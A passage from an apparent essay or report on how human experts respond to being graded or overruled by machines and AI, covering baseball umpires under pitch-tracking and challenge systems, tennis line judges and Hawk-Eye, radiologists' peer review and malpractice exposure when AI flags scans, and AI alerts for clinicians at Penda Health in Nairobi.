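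The rest of the argument applies poorly to overseers. A court's ruling is binding partly because somebody has to end the dispute, even when nobody can prove what the right answer is. A radiologist checks an AI's reading of a scan to prevent errors, and what later happens to the patient often shows whether the check worked. Judges are also accountable in ways that most overseers aren't. They hear cases in public and usually give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. A patient who never learns that someone overrode the AI can't contest the decision, so an unscored overseer would answer to fewer people than a judge does.

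Overseers therefore have a better case against particular recipients and uses of their scores than against scoring itself. Rehnquist's distinction suggests a compromise in which the employer sees only combined figures for all its overseers and an independent body holds the names. But combined figures for the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied would probably have shown that overrides did harm, and would have hidden the one judge in ten whose overrides beat the algorithm.

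## Umpires and line judges checked by cameras

A line call in tennis can be proved right or wrong, unlike the sentence a judge gives a robber. Professional tennis checks calls with Hawk-Eye, a system that uses cameras and machine learning to reconstruct the ball's path. Its average error is 3.6 millimetres, on a ball 67 millimetres wide. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is a rare job in which the machine beats even the best people. Line judges also have no obvious private information, whereas a doctor who overrides an AI may have noticed something about the patient. A line judge who disagrees with Hawk-Eye is almost always wrong.

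Tennis officials who dislike the comparison therefore can't object that the reference answer is doubtful. Baseball's first cameras were cruder, so its umpires had better grounds for complaint. In both sports the machine could correct the official's call, whereas an overseer of AI corrects the machine, so this evidence is about how experts react to a better machine rather than how well they would supervise one.

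### The QuesTec grievance

In baseball, the home plate umpire judges every pitch that the batter doesn't swing at. The pitch is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, a space above home plate that runs roughly from the batter's knees to the chest. Otherwise it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. An umpire makes about 150 of these calls in a game.

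*Umpire Analytics* (Mills, 2017) traces how Major League Baseball began to check its umpires. In the late 1990s the league asked team officials to chart pitches by hand. In 1999 the head of the umpires' union, Richie Phillips, organised a mass resignation to gain leverage in contract talks, but the league unexpectedly accepted the resignations. Twenty-two umpires lost their jobs and the union collapsed. Two years later the league installed QuesTec, a camera system that recorded where each pitch crossed the front of the plate. It eventually covered 13 ballparks.

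The league had not obtained the new union's agreement. It sent umpires computer discs showing every pitch and call from their games, and one umpire, Jerry Crawford, said he threw his in the trash as soon as they arrived. Players had doubts too, and in 2003 the pitcher Curt Schilling smashed one of the cameras.

That year the umpires filed a grievance, complaining that QuesTec was inaccurate and that the league might use it to decide who kept a job. Mills agrees that it had trouble with certain types of pitch, and with identifying a strike zone that matched what umpires called or what the league expected them to call. But Baseball Prospectus thought the umpires' representatives had damaged their credibility by exaggerating. If a pitch misses the plate by a foot, the system will call it a ball even if it misplaces the pitch by several inches, so ordinary measurement error could not have made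 QuesTec disagree with a correct umpire half the time.

The two sides settled in December 2004. Under the main term, supervisors would use videotape and visits to games to evaluate any umpire whom QuesTec rated below standard, the Associated Press reported (Blum 2004). According to Mills, the league also gave umpires some leeway in the accuracy scores and agreed not to hire or fire anyone based on the system's evidence alone.

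The settlement was part of a five-year contract that raised pay by 5% a year. It also gave jobs or severance pay to nine umpires who had lost their posts in 1999. Larry Gibson, the new union's lawyer, called the agreement "quite acceptable" and said every umpire had met the standard that season after a supervisor adjusted the scores. The standard was easy to accept because nobody had failed it, as with the British heart surgeons' first published results. The umpires were also in a weak bargaining position, which is when Porter expects experts to give in to numbers.

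### Better grades and fewer strikes

In 2009 the league replaced QuesTec with Zone Evaluation, which located pitches to within about half an inch and gave umpires an online report after every game they worked behind the plate. By then anyone with some programming skill could download the same pitch data, so outsiders too could grade the umpires.

Umpires called 84.1% of pitches correctly in 2008, according to *Strike Zone Update Part 2* (2025) on the baseball analysis site FanGraphs. By 2025 their accuracy had reached a record 92.83%, as FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports. Umpires improved even though pitches had become harder to judge.

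Some of the improvement in umpires' calls came from turnover. FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 1* explains that young umpires who had needed good electronic grades to win promotion gradually replaced older umpires who had been promoted without needing them. Every major league umpire got the grades, so there was no ungraded group to compare them with to measure how much the feedback itself helped.

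The official grades were much more lenient than these figures. If an umpire called a strike on a pitch that missed the zone by less than two inches, the league counted the call as correct. The Ringer's *Accountability Culture Is Dead. ABS Is the Exception* (2026) cites an ESPN report that the best umpire scored 98.5% on this measure and the worst 96%. The union had won a margin of error because the cameras were unreliable, and the league kept a generous one long after the cameras had improved.

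The five-year labour agreement that the league and the union reached in December 2024 changed that. Newsday reports that it was their fifth in a row without a dispute. The new margin was three-quarters of an inch on either side of the zone's edge. The table shows how the league would grade four pitches under each rule.

| Where the pitch crossed | Strike call, old margin | Ball call, old margin | Strike call, new margin | Ball call, new margin |
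|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 inches outside the zone | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 0.5 inches outside | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 0.5 inches inside | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 1.5 inches inside | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

A FanGraphs reader pointed out that this gave umpires an incentive to call a ball when unsure about a borderline pitch, whereas a strike had been the safer call under the old rule. The margin is now equal on both sides, and 55% of the borderline pitches that umpires have to judge miss the zone.

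Umpires called more balls in 2025. Their accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 percentage points, the largest drop on record, while their overall accuracy reached its peak. In the first month of the season, umpires called balls on 12.8% of pitches in the zone, the highest share for an opening month since 2017 (Bleacher Report, 2025). Pitchers and catchers complained that the zone had shrunk. According to Sports Illustrated, the league had changed only how it graded umpires and had not told them to call a smaller zone.

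The new margin probably wasn't the only cause, because accuracy inside the zone had also fallen in each of the three previous seasons. About 68% of the pitches umpires judge are outside the zone, so even a plain accuracy percentage rewards umpires who lean towards calling balls. A hospital that scored its overseers on total accuracy could likewise push them to accept the AI's answer when in doubt, since that answer is usually right.

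### Players appeal to the machine

In 2026, players could appeal ball and strike calls to a machine for the first time in regular-season major league games. Under the Automated Ball-Strike System, or ABS, each team starts a game with two challenges and keeps a challenge if it succeeds. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and they must do so within two seconds. The system uses cameras to determine whether the pitch was a strike, and the stadium and television audiences see the result.

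Players challenged 10,557 calls in the regular season and won 5,686 of those challenges, or 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Players challenge only the calls they think are wrong, so this is not the umpires' error rate. An umpire who missed one pitch all night would have an overturn rate of 100% if that were the only call challenged.

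Players made 4.35 challenges per game, about 3% of the calls an umpire makes, and won about 2.3 of them. The league put umpires' accuracy in the first two weeks at 93.5%, according to Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026). If that rate held all season, umpires missed about ten pitches a game, and challenges corrected less than a quarter of those misses.

The overturn rate also depends on who is challenging and what is at stake. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) shows that by mid-June players had won 59% of challenges on the first pitch to a batter, but 38% when the next ball or strike would end the batter's turn. The more likely explanation is that players risk weaker challenges when a single call matters more, though umpires may also find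 some situations harder. If a hospital reviewed only the overrides that colleagues disputed, the share found to be wrong would likewise depend on which ones they chose to dispute.

### What the umpires said

The umpires' union had repeatedly agreed in its contracts to the development of an automated strike zone, but its representative voted against the 2026 system. Working umpires have said little in public. According to FanSided, Ken Rosenthal of *The Athletic* reported that both the league and the union preferred that they not speak publicly. Some told Rosenthal privately that they were being held to a "near-impossible standard".

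Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) notes that the challenge system appears to have no margin of error, so a player's challenge can overturn a call that the league would not count against the umpire in its grading. EssentiallySports (2026) reports another complaint, that hourly employees helped set each batter's strike zone.

Retired umpires spoke more freely. In Associated Press' *Ex-ump Richie Garcia worries current umps will be embarrassed*, Garcia said that nobody likes "to be humiliated in front of 30,000, 40,000 people" and complained that the league was trusting "some computer geek" over its umpires. Sam Holbrook expected the system to correct the worst mistakes and to show how good umpires really were. When baseball's existing video reviews overturned his calls, Ted Barrett felt he had failed at the job, but he was also relieved that his mistake hadn't lost a team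 the game.

Rob Manfred, the league's commissioner, told the *New York Times* that umpires had been more receptive to letting the machine call every pitch than to challenges, "because nobody knows what he would have called" (quoted in Dodger Blue's *Rob Manfred*, 2025). Challenges show when the umpire was wrong. Manfred had bargained with the union and may not describe its wishes fairly, but the preference makes sense. Full automation would take away the umpire's best-known task, but it would also leave no record of mistakes. If Manfred is right, some experts would rather give up a decision than keep it and have a machine correct them in public.

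In July 2026, FanSided's *CB Bucknor’s retirement proves the ABS system is already working* reported that seven umpires planned to accept a buyout and retire after the season. One was CB Bucknor, who had missed 20 calls in a single game that spring. New York's heart surgeons with the highest death rates had also tended to leave practice after each report. But umpires had been offered retirement packages as early as 2004, so the departures don't prove that the challenge system drove anyone out.

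### Did umpires call pitches differently in 2026?

Umpires' accuracy in the first two weeks of the season was 0.8 percentage points higher than over the same number of games in 2025. However, the league had also changed the definition of the strike zone used to judge their calls, which people still set, however precisely the cameras can locate a ball. Baseball Savant (2026), the league's statistics site, explains that until 2025 it measured the zone at the front of the plate and adjusted it to the batter's stance. From 2026 it measured the zone at the middle of the plate and based it on the batter's height. The top is now at 53.5% of that height and the bottom at 27%, so for a six-foot batter the zone runs from about 19 to 39 inches above the ground.

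Umpires called fewer high strikes. LRS (2026), a technology vendor, found that early in 2026 umpires called strikes on 40.8% of fastballs that passed over the plate up to four inches above the new top edge, down from 54.3% in 2025. Batters walked in 9.8% of their turns in the first month, compared with 8.4% in all of 2025, according to Bear 95.3. Cold weather usually raises walks in spring, but the increase was large even allowing for that.

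Fox News attributes the change partly to the embarrassment of being overturned. That is plausible, but umpires who were just following the new definition would also have called fewer high strikes. FanSided (2026) calculates that called strikes on borderline pitches fell from 2.3% of all pitches in 2022 to 1.6% in 2025, then to 1.5% in the first third of 2026. Most of that decline came before players could challenge calls in regular major league games. Baseball therefore provides better evidence about how umpires respond to being graded than about how they respond to being corrected in public.

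### Tennis officials overruled in public

Men's professional tennis first let players challenge line calls in March 2006, at a tournament in Florida. A player had two or three challenges per set and kept a challenge if it succeeded. A large screen showed Hawk-Eye's reconstruction of the bounce to the players and the crowd.

Almog and colleagues studied whether this changed the officials' own calls. Hawk-Eye was already recording matches for television before challenges began, so the researchers could see where balls had landed in those earlier matches. In later matches, a call listed as correct might have been right originally or corrected after a challenge. To tell these apart, the researchers matched the bounces to records of the challenges, and they watched recordings of 43 matches to check their method. It had matched about 5% of the challenges they checked to the wrong point.

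The final sample included 109 matches from before challenges began and 589 from after. A match had up to ten officials, including a chair umpire who could overrule the line judges, so the researchers scored each crew as a whole. Before challenges began, crews were wrong on 0.61% of all bounces, but on 13.9% of those within 100 millimetres of the line and 32.9% of those within 20 millimetres.

| Bounces | Error rate before challenges | Change after | Statistically significant? |
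|---|---|---|---|
| All within 100 mm of the line | 13.9% | −1.1 points | No |
| Up to 20 mm out | about 25% | +8.5 points | Yes |
| Serves within 20 mm | 31.9% | +7.3 points | Yes |
| Other shots within 20 mm | 32.5% | −3.1 points | No |
| Serves 20 to 100 mm from the line | 9.1% | −1.7 points | Yes |
| Other shots 20 to 100 mm from the line | 8.0% | −2.0 points | Yes |

The fall of 1.1 percentage points in the first row is the 8% improvement that summaries of the study usually lead with. Once the researchers allow for differences between tennis points and between matches, that fall could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger for the 34% rise in errors on balls that landed just out. Errors on balls that landed just in fell by 4.1 and 7.7 percentage points in the two 20-millimetre bands nearest the line.

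Both changes happened because officials began to call more close balls in. Of the balls that landed within 20 millimetres of the line, they called 42.8% in before challenges and 49% afterwards. About 51% of these balls really were in, so officials had been calling too many out, perhaps because people tend to see a moving object slightly further along its path than it is. Calling more balls in brought officials closer to the right proportion, but it didn't help them tell which close balls were in, and on the closest serves they made more mistakes than before.

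The rules explain why officials preferred to call close balls in. If an official wrongly calls a ball in and the player challenges, the player gets the point they should have won. If an official wrongly calls a ball out, play stops and the rally can't be resumed. The chair umpire has to judge whether the other player could have returned the ball before deciding whether to replay the point or award it, and either decision may infuriate one of the players.

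The change took more than a year to develop fully. A senior official who had helped introduce Hawk-Eye told the researchers that nobody had instructed crews to call more balls in. The shift was larger in the early rounds of tournaments, where more officials were part-timers, and was not statistically significant from the quarter-finals on. Higher stakes in the later rounds don't seem to explain this, since the researchers found no such difference between major and minor tournaments.

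### The price of being overruled

Almog and colleagues then estimated how much officials disliked having a call overturned. In their model, an official gains 1 from a correct call and nothing from a wrong one. Watching more closely makes a correct call more likely but takes effort, so officials watch only as closely as they find worth the effort. If a challenge overturns the call, the official gets 1 + c, where the 1 is for the correct result and c is a penalty for having been caught. Someone who felt only Barrett's relief would have a c of zero. If c is −1, the shame cancels the relief, and below −1 the official would rather the mistake had stood.

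Before challenges began in 2006, officials were right on 84.9% of the close balls they called in and 87.6% of those they called out. The researchers used a model to estimate how much effort attention must have required for officials to settle for this accuracy. They assumed that attention was no harder or easier after 2006, so they could attribute any change in calls to the penalty for being overruled.

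For wrongly calling a ball out, the estimate of c was −1.374. An overturned call of this kind was therefore worth −0.374 to the official, compared with zero for a mistake that nobody corrected. Relative to a correct call, which is worth 1, that is a loss of 1.374 instead of 1, hence the finding that officials cared 37% more about wrongly stopping play. For wrongly calling a ball in, c was −0.903, which is not clearly different from −1, so officials seem to have minded those errors about as much as before.

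The 37% applies only to mistakes that players challenged. They challenged about 45% of the wrong "out" calls, so on average officials minded a wrong "out" call about 17% more than before (0.449 × 0.374). Allowing for chance, the 37% could be anywhere from about 14% to 61%. The estimate also assumes that officials had previously minded both kinds of mistake equally, and it relies on a before-and-after comparison with no separate group of tournaments to show what would have happened without challenges.

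The men's tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess officials in these years, and it suspended or dismissed them only for misconduct, not for poor calls. Television commentators could see Hawk-Eye's results even before players could challenge calls. With challenges, a player could now have a call reversed in front of the crowd, and a wrong "out" call could start an argument. The study can't separate the effect of the embarrassment of a reversal from that of the arguments, but neither depended on officials being scored.

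Baseball umpires leaned towards calling balls when only their grades were at stake. Tennis officials weren't graded, but they still shifted towards the kind of mistake that had milder consequences for them, much as doctors do when they practise defensively. An institution that promised never to use overseers' scores for pay or promotion would therefore remove only one of these pressures. If it still discussed every wrong override in front of colleagues but never mentioned the AI errors that overseers let through, we would expect overseers to override less.

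Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight in *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) that final decisions were nonetheless far better with Hawk-Eye than before. The study measured officials' own calls, before challenges corrected many of the mistakes.

### Wimbledon without line judges

By the time of the study, Almog and colleagues saw only social, labour and cost reasons to keep human line calls. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced all 300 of its line judges with Hawk-Eye, after 147 years of using them. Feng Li (2025), a professor of information management at Bayes Business School in London, reports that 18 cameras covered the lines and that the tournament kept about 80 former line judges as on-court assistants, with no power to make calls. Players could no longer embarrass a line judge with a challenge, because people no longer made the line calls.

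The system failed in a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. A ball from Kartal landed out, but Hawk-Eye didn't register it, and Pavlyuchenkova had to replay a point she had clearly won. "You took the game away from me," she told the umpire. As far as Li could tell, Wimbledon had no formal process for challenging the machine or letting an official override it during a match. A line judge might have been wrong about a third of the closest balls, but could have called the ones the machine missed.

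## Radiologists, scored peer review and disagreement with AI

Tennis officials had a machine's judgment imposed on them, but American radiologists set up their own system of measurement. Since 2002, many have scored one another's work through RADPEER, a programme of their professional body, the American College of Radiology. Some radiologists have since turned against the scores. AI has also created a second comparison that nobody planned, because when an AI reads the same scan, its answer stays on file and a patient's lawyer can later compare it with the radiologist's.

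### How radiologists score one another

A radiologist who reads a new scan often compares it with an older one of the same part of the body, and so forms an opinion of the earlier report. The American College of Radiology's *RADPEER* explains that peer review only requires scoring that report, so nobody has to read extra scans.

A score of 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report. A 2 marks an understandable miss, and a 3 marks a miss on something a radiologist should get right most of the time. A letter shows whether the mistake was likely to matter to the patient's care. According to the American College of Radiology's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, each record also carries codes for the reviewer and the reviewed physician, and can list interpretation, perception or communication as the reason for the disagreement.

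In the programme's early years, reviewers recorded a disagreement of any kind in roughly 3% of reviews, and a serious one in well under 1%. The overall disagreement rate is close to the error rate in typical practice, which *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* puts at about 4%. Because most scans are normal, a low overall rate can hide many missed findings. The same paper cites research in which radiologists erred on 33% of films that contained an abnormality. If one scan in ten is abnormal and radiologists miss a third of those, they are wrong on only 3.3% of all scans.

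Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* describes criticism of the programme by Jason Itri and colleagues, who say that studies that look for disagreements find disagreement rates from 3% to 37%. RADPEER's figures are at the very bottom of that range.

Under-reporting is a likely reason. Reviewers choose which old reports to score, can usually see who wrote them, and may soon have their own work scored by the same colleague. A reviewer who spots an embarrassing miss can phone the colleague and score a different case. This would leave no trace in the data, so the evidence for it is indirect. Departments that have looked into their serious errors found that they had usually learned of them from referring doctors, surgical and pathology results, or complaints, and rarely from random audits.

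Reviewers also apply the scale very differently. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 raters scored the same cases, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sorting the scores into two groups, by whether a case would go to further review, raised kappa only to 0.20. In 20 cases, the raters could not agree that there had been a discrepancy. A radiologist's RADPEER record therefore depends heavily on who reviewed the cases.

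### Learning without scores

Peer learning does away with scores. Radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including their own mistakes and sometimes an especially good catch. The radiologist involved gets private feedback, and the department discusses selected cases without naming anyone.

Its advocates argue that a score makes people hide the errors a department most needs to hear about. A radiologist who thinks a 3 could damage a friend's career will give a 1, and nobody will learn from the error. They also see little point in sampling cases at random, because most of the sample will be correct readings of normal scans.

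Critics reply that peer learning gives up accountability. A department that collects interesting mistakes can't calculate anyone's error rate, because it doesn't know how many cases each person read correctly or how many errors went unsubmitted. It could discuss a dozen missed tumours in a year and not notice that one radiologist had missed seven of them. Random sampling is intended to let departments calculate error rates.

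Each side is right about the faults in the other's system. RADPEER's scores are too inconsistent to rank anyone, so a department that abandons them loses less accountability than critics of peer learning suppose. But a bad score is a reason to find a better one, and peer learning drops scoring instead. Radiologists have identified specific faults in a measure that their own profession runs, as we would expect if they were sincerely worried about bad measurement. But the remedy many of them prefer also leaves individual radiologists without a score.

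There is little outcome data to settle the matter. Departments that switch tend to report how many cases people submit and how they feel about the programme, neither of which measures whether patients get fewer wrong diagnoses.

The college's accreditation programmes accept both peer learning and scored review as ways for a practice to check its physicians' work. The college is also preparing to replace RADPEER with RADPEER QI, which will keep the existing review process and add case conferences, a record of learning opportunities and a designated peer learning leader.

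### What mock jurors made of an AI's answer

Peer review depends on radiologists being willing to write down their disagreements with colleagues. An AI reads every scan it receives and gives its result even when that differs from the radiologist's. American state laws generally keep peer review records out of malpractice trials, but a jury may see an AI's result.

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how a jury might use it in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, each participant read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. For 652 people it was a brain bleed that caused irreversible damage, and for 682 others it was a lung cancer that killed the patient. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, with a "no"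 counting as a verdict for the patient.

The researchers randomly assigned jurors to one of five versions of the story. One version had no AI. In two, the AI also missed the abnormality, and in the other two, the AI found it. One version of each pair also gave the AI's error rate. Jurors were told that 1% of the scans the AI cleared contained an abnormality if it had missed this one, or that 50% of its alarms were false if it had found it.

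| What jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% of its all-clears wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, 50% of its alarms false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct alarm from the AI raised the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist by 16.6 percentage points in the bleed case and 13.5 in the cancer case, even though the radiologist's mistake was the same with or without the alarm. When the AI made that mistake too, it did not clearly reduce blame for the radiologist unless jurors also knew how rarely the AI missed anything.

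Jurors had some reason to be harsher, because a radiologist who misses a bleed after a warning had a better chance of finding it than one who had no warning. But a warning is weaker evidence when the AI is often wrong, and jurors in the bleed case took this into account. When they knew that half the alarms were false, they blamed the radiologist no more than if there had been no AI. In the cancer case, the same information lowered the figure by only 5.6 points. With about 136 people in each group, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

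A good AI can still raise this many false alarms. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of AI systems that look for blood clots in the lungs. On average, these systems detected 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. If 100 of 1,000 patients had a clot, such a system would flag 88 of them along with 126 of the other 900, so 59% of its alarms would be false. Jurors who hear only that the AI flagged a scan are likely to think this is much stronger evidence than it is.

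The experiments are limited because participants read a short account alone, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and argues about the verdict. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports few legal precedents so far, but they may come soon. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures that the radiologist Leonard Berlin collected in Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. Berlin also thought jurors found it hard to excuse a radiologist for missing an abnormality once somebody had pointed it out to them on the image, and an AI's mark on the scan points it out in advance.

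### Would doctors judge a colleague differently?

German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so lay people's views of AI matter less there. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) put the same case to 248 German physicians, 1,358 German lay people and 1,202 American lay people. The study repeated and extended a 2021 American experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In the case, a patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

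| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | American lay people | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Other dose | 4.74 | 5.31 |

The Americans rated the doctor about 0.4 points lower for going against the AI, whichever dose the patient received. The German physicians gave higher ratings overall, and the 0.24-point drop for giving the standard dose against the AI's advice could be chance. But they rated a colleague 0.76 points lower for giving a non-standard dose against the AI's advice, so medical training evidently didn't stop them from penalizing disagreement with the AI.

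Tacconelli and colleagues stress the more reassuring result that when the AI recommended a non-standard dose, people in all three samples thought it about equally reasonable to accept or reject the advice. A doctor who rejects unusual advice can cite standard care as a defence, but a radiologist who rejects an AI's alarm usually can't, because standard care doesn't determine whether a particular grey patch is a bleed.

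### Only the wrong overrides reach court

A malpractice suit is a very poor way to score an overseer, because it starts with an injured patient. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and half the alarms are false. A radiologist rejects 45 of the false alarms and, by mistake, five of the true ones. Nine in ten of these overrides are right, and they add a net 40 correct answers to the AI's total. A measure of value added would count all 50 overrides, but only the five mistakes can lead to a lawsuit for a missed diagnosis. The 45 patients who were spared unnecessary treatment have no complaint, and most will never know they were spared it.

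The radiologist can avoid the risk by accepting every alarm. Half the patients flagged would then get a wrong diagnosis although they are healthy, and for a suspected clot that can mean weeks of blood thinners, which cause bleeding. Less drastically, the radiologist can order another scan. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he was concerned about such defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. Baird, in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, likewise says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the AI, at a cost to patients.

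The pressure applies only when the AI raises an alarm. A radiologist who sees a bleed where the AI found nothing takes little legal risk by reporting it. We should therefore expect radiologists who fear lawsuits to reject fewer alarms but to remain just as willing to report findings that the AI missed.

A second experiment suggests a partial remedy. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gave 282 people a similar case of a missed brain bleed, in which the radiologist had read the scan either once or twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors blamed the radiologist after one reading and 53% after two. The radiologist missed the bleed either way, so jurors were giving credit for the effort, which an accuracy score would not do.

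Reading everything twice takes time, and a hospital that bought AI to speed up its radiologists may not want to pay for the extra time. AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment did not cover cases where the AI misses the abnormality. A rule requiring two readings could also become a formality, with radiologists recording a second look to protect themselves.

### What happened in one hospital system

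Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues provide the best evidence of how radiologists behave when an AI's answer is recorded. They studied 117,063 scans for suspected lung clots, read by 389 radiologists at a large American academic health system. The health system introduced an AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the AI found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. A scan with no finding kept its place and got a grey marker.

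Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's alarms in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout. Either fear of lawsuits or learning from experience that the alarms were usually right could explain this pattern. The study can't separate learning from deference, and it didn't test the effect of liability. The scans end in August 2024, before the *NEJM AI* experiment came out, so the radiologists can't have been reacting to its results, though they may already have worried about lawsuits.

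Deference seems to have been far from universal. Even after five years with the AI, some radiologists rejected half of its alarms while others accepted nearly all. If legal risk had dominated their decisions, their rejection rates would probably have become more alike. Patients' death rates stayed about the same after the AI arrived, while the average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4. However, death rates could miss a modest number of wrong diagnoses.

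The software also recorded whether a radiologist's cursor had hovered over an alert. Radiologists who hovered over about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of the AI's alarms. Those who hovered over 8% agreed with 81%, as did those who hovered over 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the 8% group was mostly bypassing the AI and the 45% group was checking it closely. The two groups would get the same agreement score, although one may have been overseeing the AI much better than the other. The cursor log could help a hospital tell them apart, but it could also help a lawyer show that a radiologist had never looked at the warning.

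### The proposed liability shield

Doctors' representatives have responded by trying to shift legal risk away from doctors. In October 2026 the American Medical Association set out a framework dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also criticized contracts that make customers cover a vendor's legal losses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

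In November the association went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under the proposal, described in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), developers and vendors would pay instead, as would hospitals, insurers and others that had required doctors to use the product. AI companies would also have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

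The association's complaint about who is held liable now is fair. In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a heart screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A vendor can thus defend itself by pointing to the doctor's authority to override its product. The association also points out that an AI may base plausible advice on incomplete laboratory results, and that the doctor may have no way to check its inputs. It is hard to justify blaming an overseer for an error that nobody in that position could have found.

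But the shield, as described, would do little for the radiologist in the mock trials, whose patient was harmed because the radiologist disagreed with an AI that was right. A law that protected doctors who accept an AI's wrong answer, but not those who reject a right one, would make it even safer for doctors to defer to the AI. Much would depend on how courts read "as intended". If they took it to require an independent check of each answer, a doctor who had simply clicked "accept" would lose the protection.

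The association's demand for performance data could do more to protect honest disagreement with the AI, because jurors in the bleed case stopped penalising disagreement once they knew how often the alarms were false. The association asks for data only about the AI. A radiologist whose recorded overrides were mostly correct would have an even stronger defence before a jury, but this would require someone to score the radiologist's overrides.

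## Clinicians in Nairobi working under AI alerts

To defend a radiologist's overrides, a hospital would have to record them and find out which were right. Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, took the first of these steps in 2025. It counted how often each clinician left an AI's warnings unresolved and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues, but the counts did not reflect whether the clinician or the AI had been right.

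Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, spend another year as supervised interns, and can then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one of them, Vyonne Njeri, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to call on.

### A button that clinicians could ignore

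Penda introduced its tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. At first, clinicians had to click a button to have an OpenAI model comment on a patient's record. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. Researchers from PATH, a global health nonprofit, interviewed the staff, so clinicians were not speaking to their employer. Seven said they were sceptical at first and feared the tool would replace them, but that this faded with training and colleagues' support. Some used it only for difficult cases. When clinicians rated the AI's responses, 99.5% of the ratings were positive.

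Clinicians often liked the advice without acting on it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from this period in which a clinician had asked for the AI's advice. The clinician changed nothing in 62% of them. Clinicians acted on 22% of the advice that could have made a patient safer, but on 58% of the harmful recommendations (67 of 115).

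Part of the clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice probably comes from how the reviewers counted. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician "follows" such advice by doing nothing, but has to change the plan to follow good advice.

### How the warning became a measure

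The second version, which Penda launched in January 2025, started without a click. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Each time the clinician finished a part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the software sent everything recorded so far to the AI, which returned a colour. Green meant no concern. Yellow rang a small bell that the clinician could ignore. Red opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before going on. The clinician could then leave the plan alone or change it, in which case the AI checked again and returned a new colour.

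Penda's managers decided which problems triggered a red alert, such as missing vital signs. Gaps in the patient's history at first triggered so many that the managers loosened the rule, although they thought these alerts were reasonable in principle. Clinicians also had some influence over the rules. After they gave feedback in surveys and online discussions, Penda stopped the AI from asking for tests that its clinics couldn't do.

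A visit was "left in red" if the AI's final rating of any part of the record was red. Penda's managers made the share of visits left in red their main indicator, and they could calculate it for each clinician. An alert meant to warn a clinician about a patient therefore also counted against the clinician if it stayed red.

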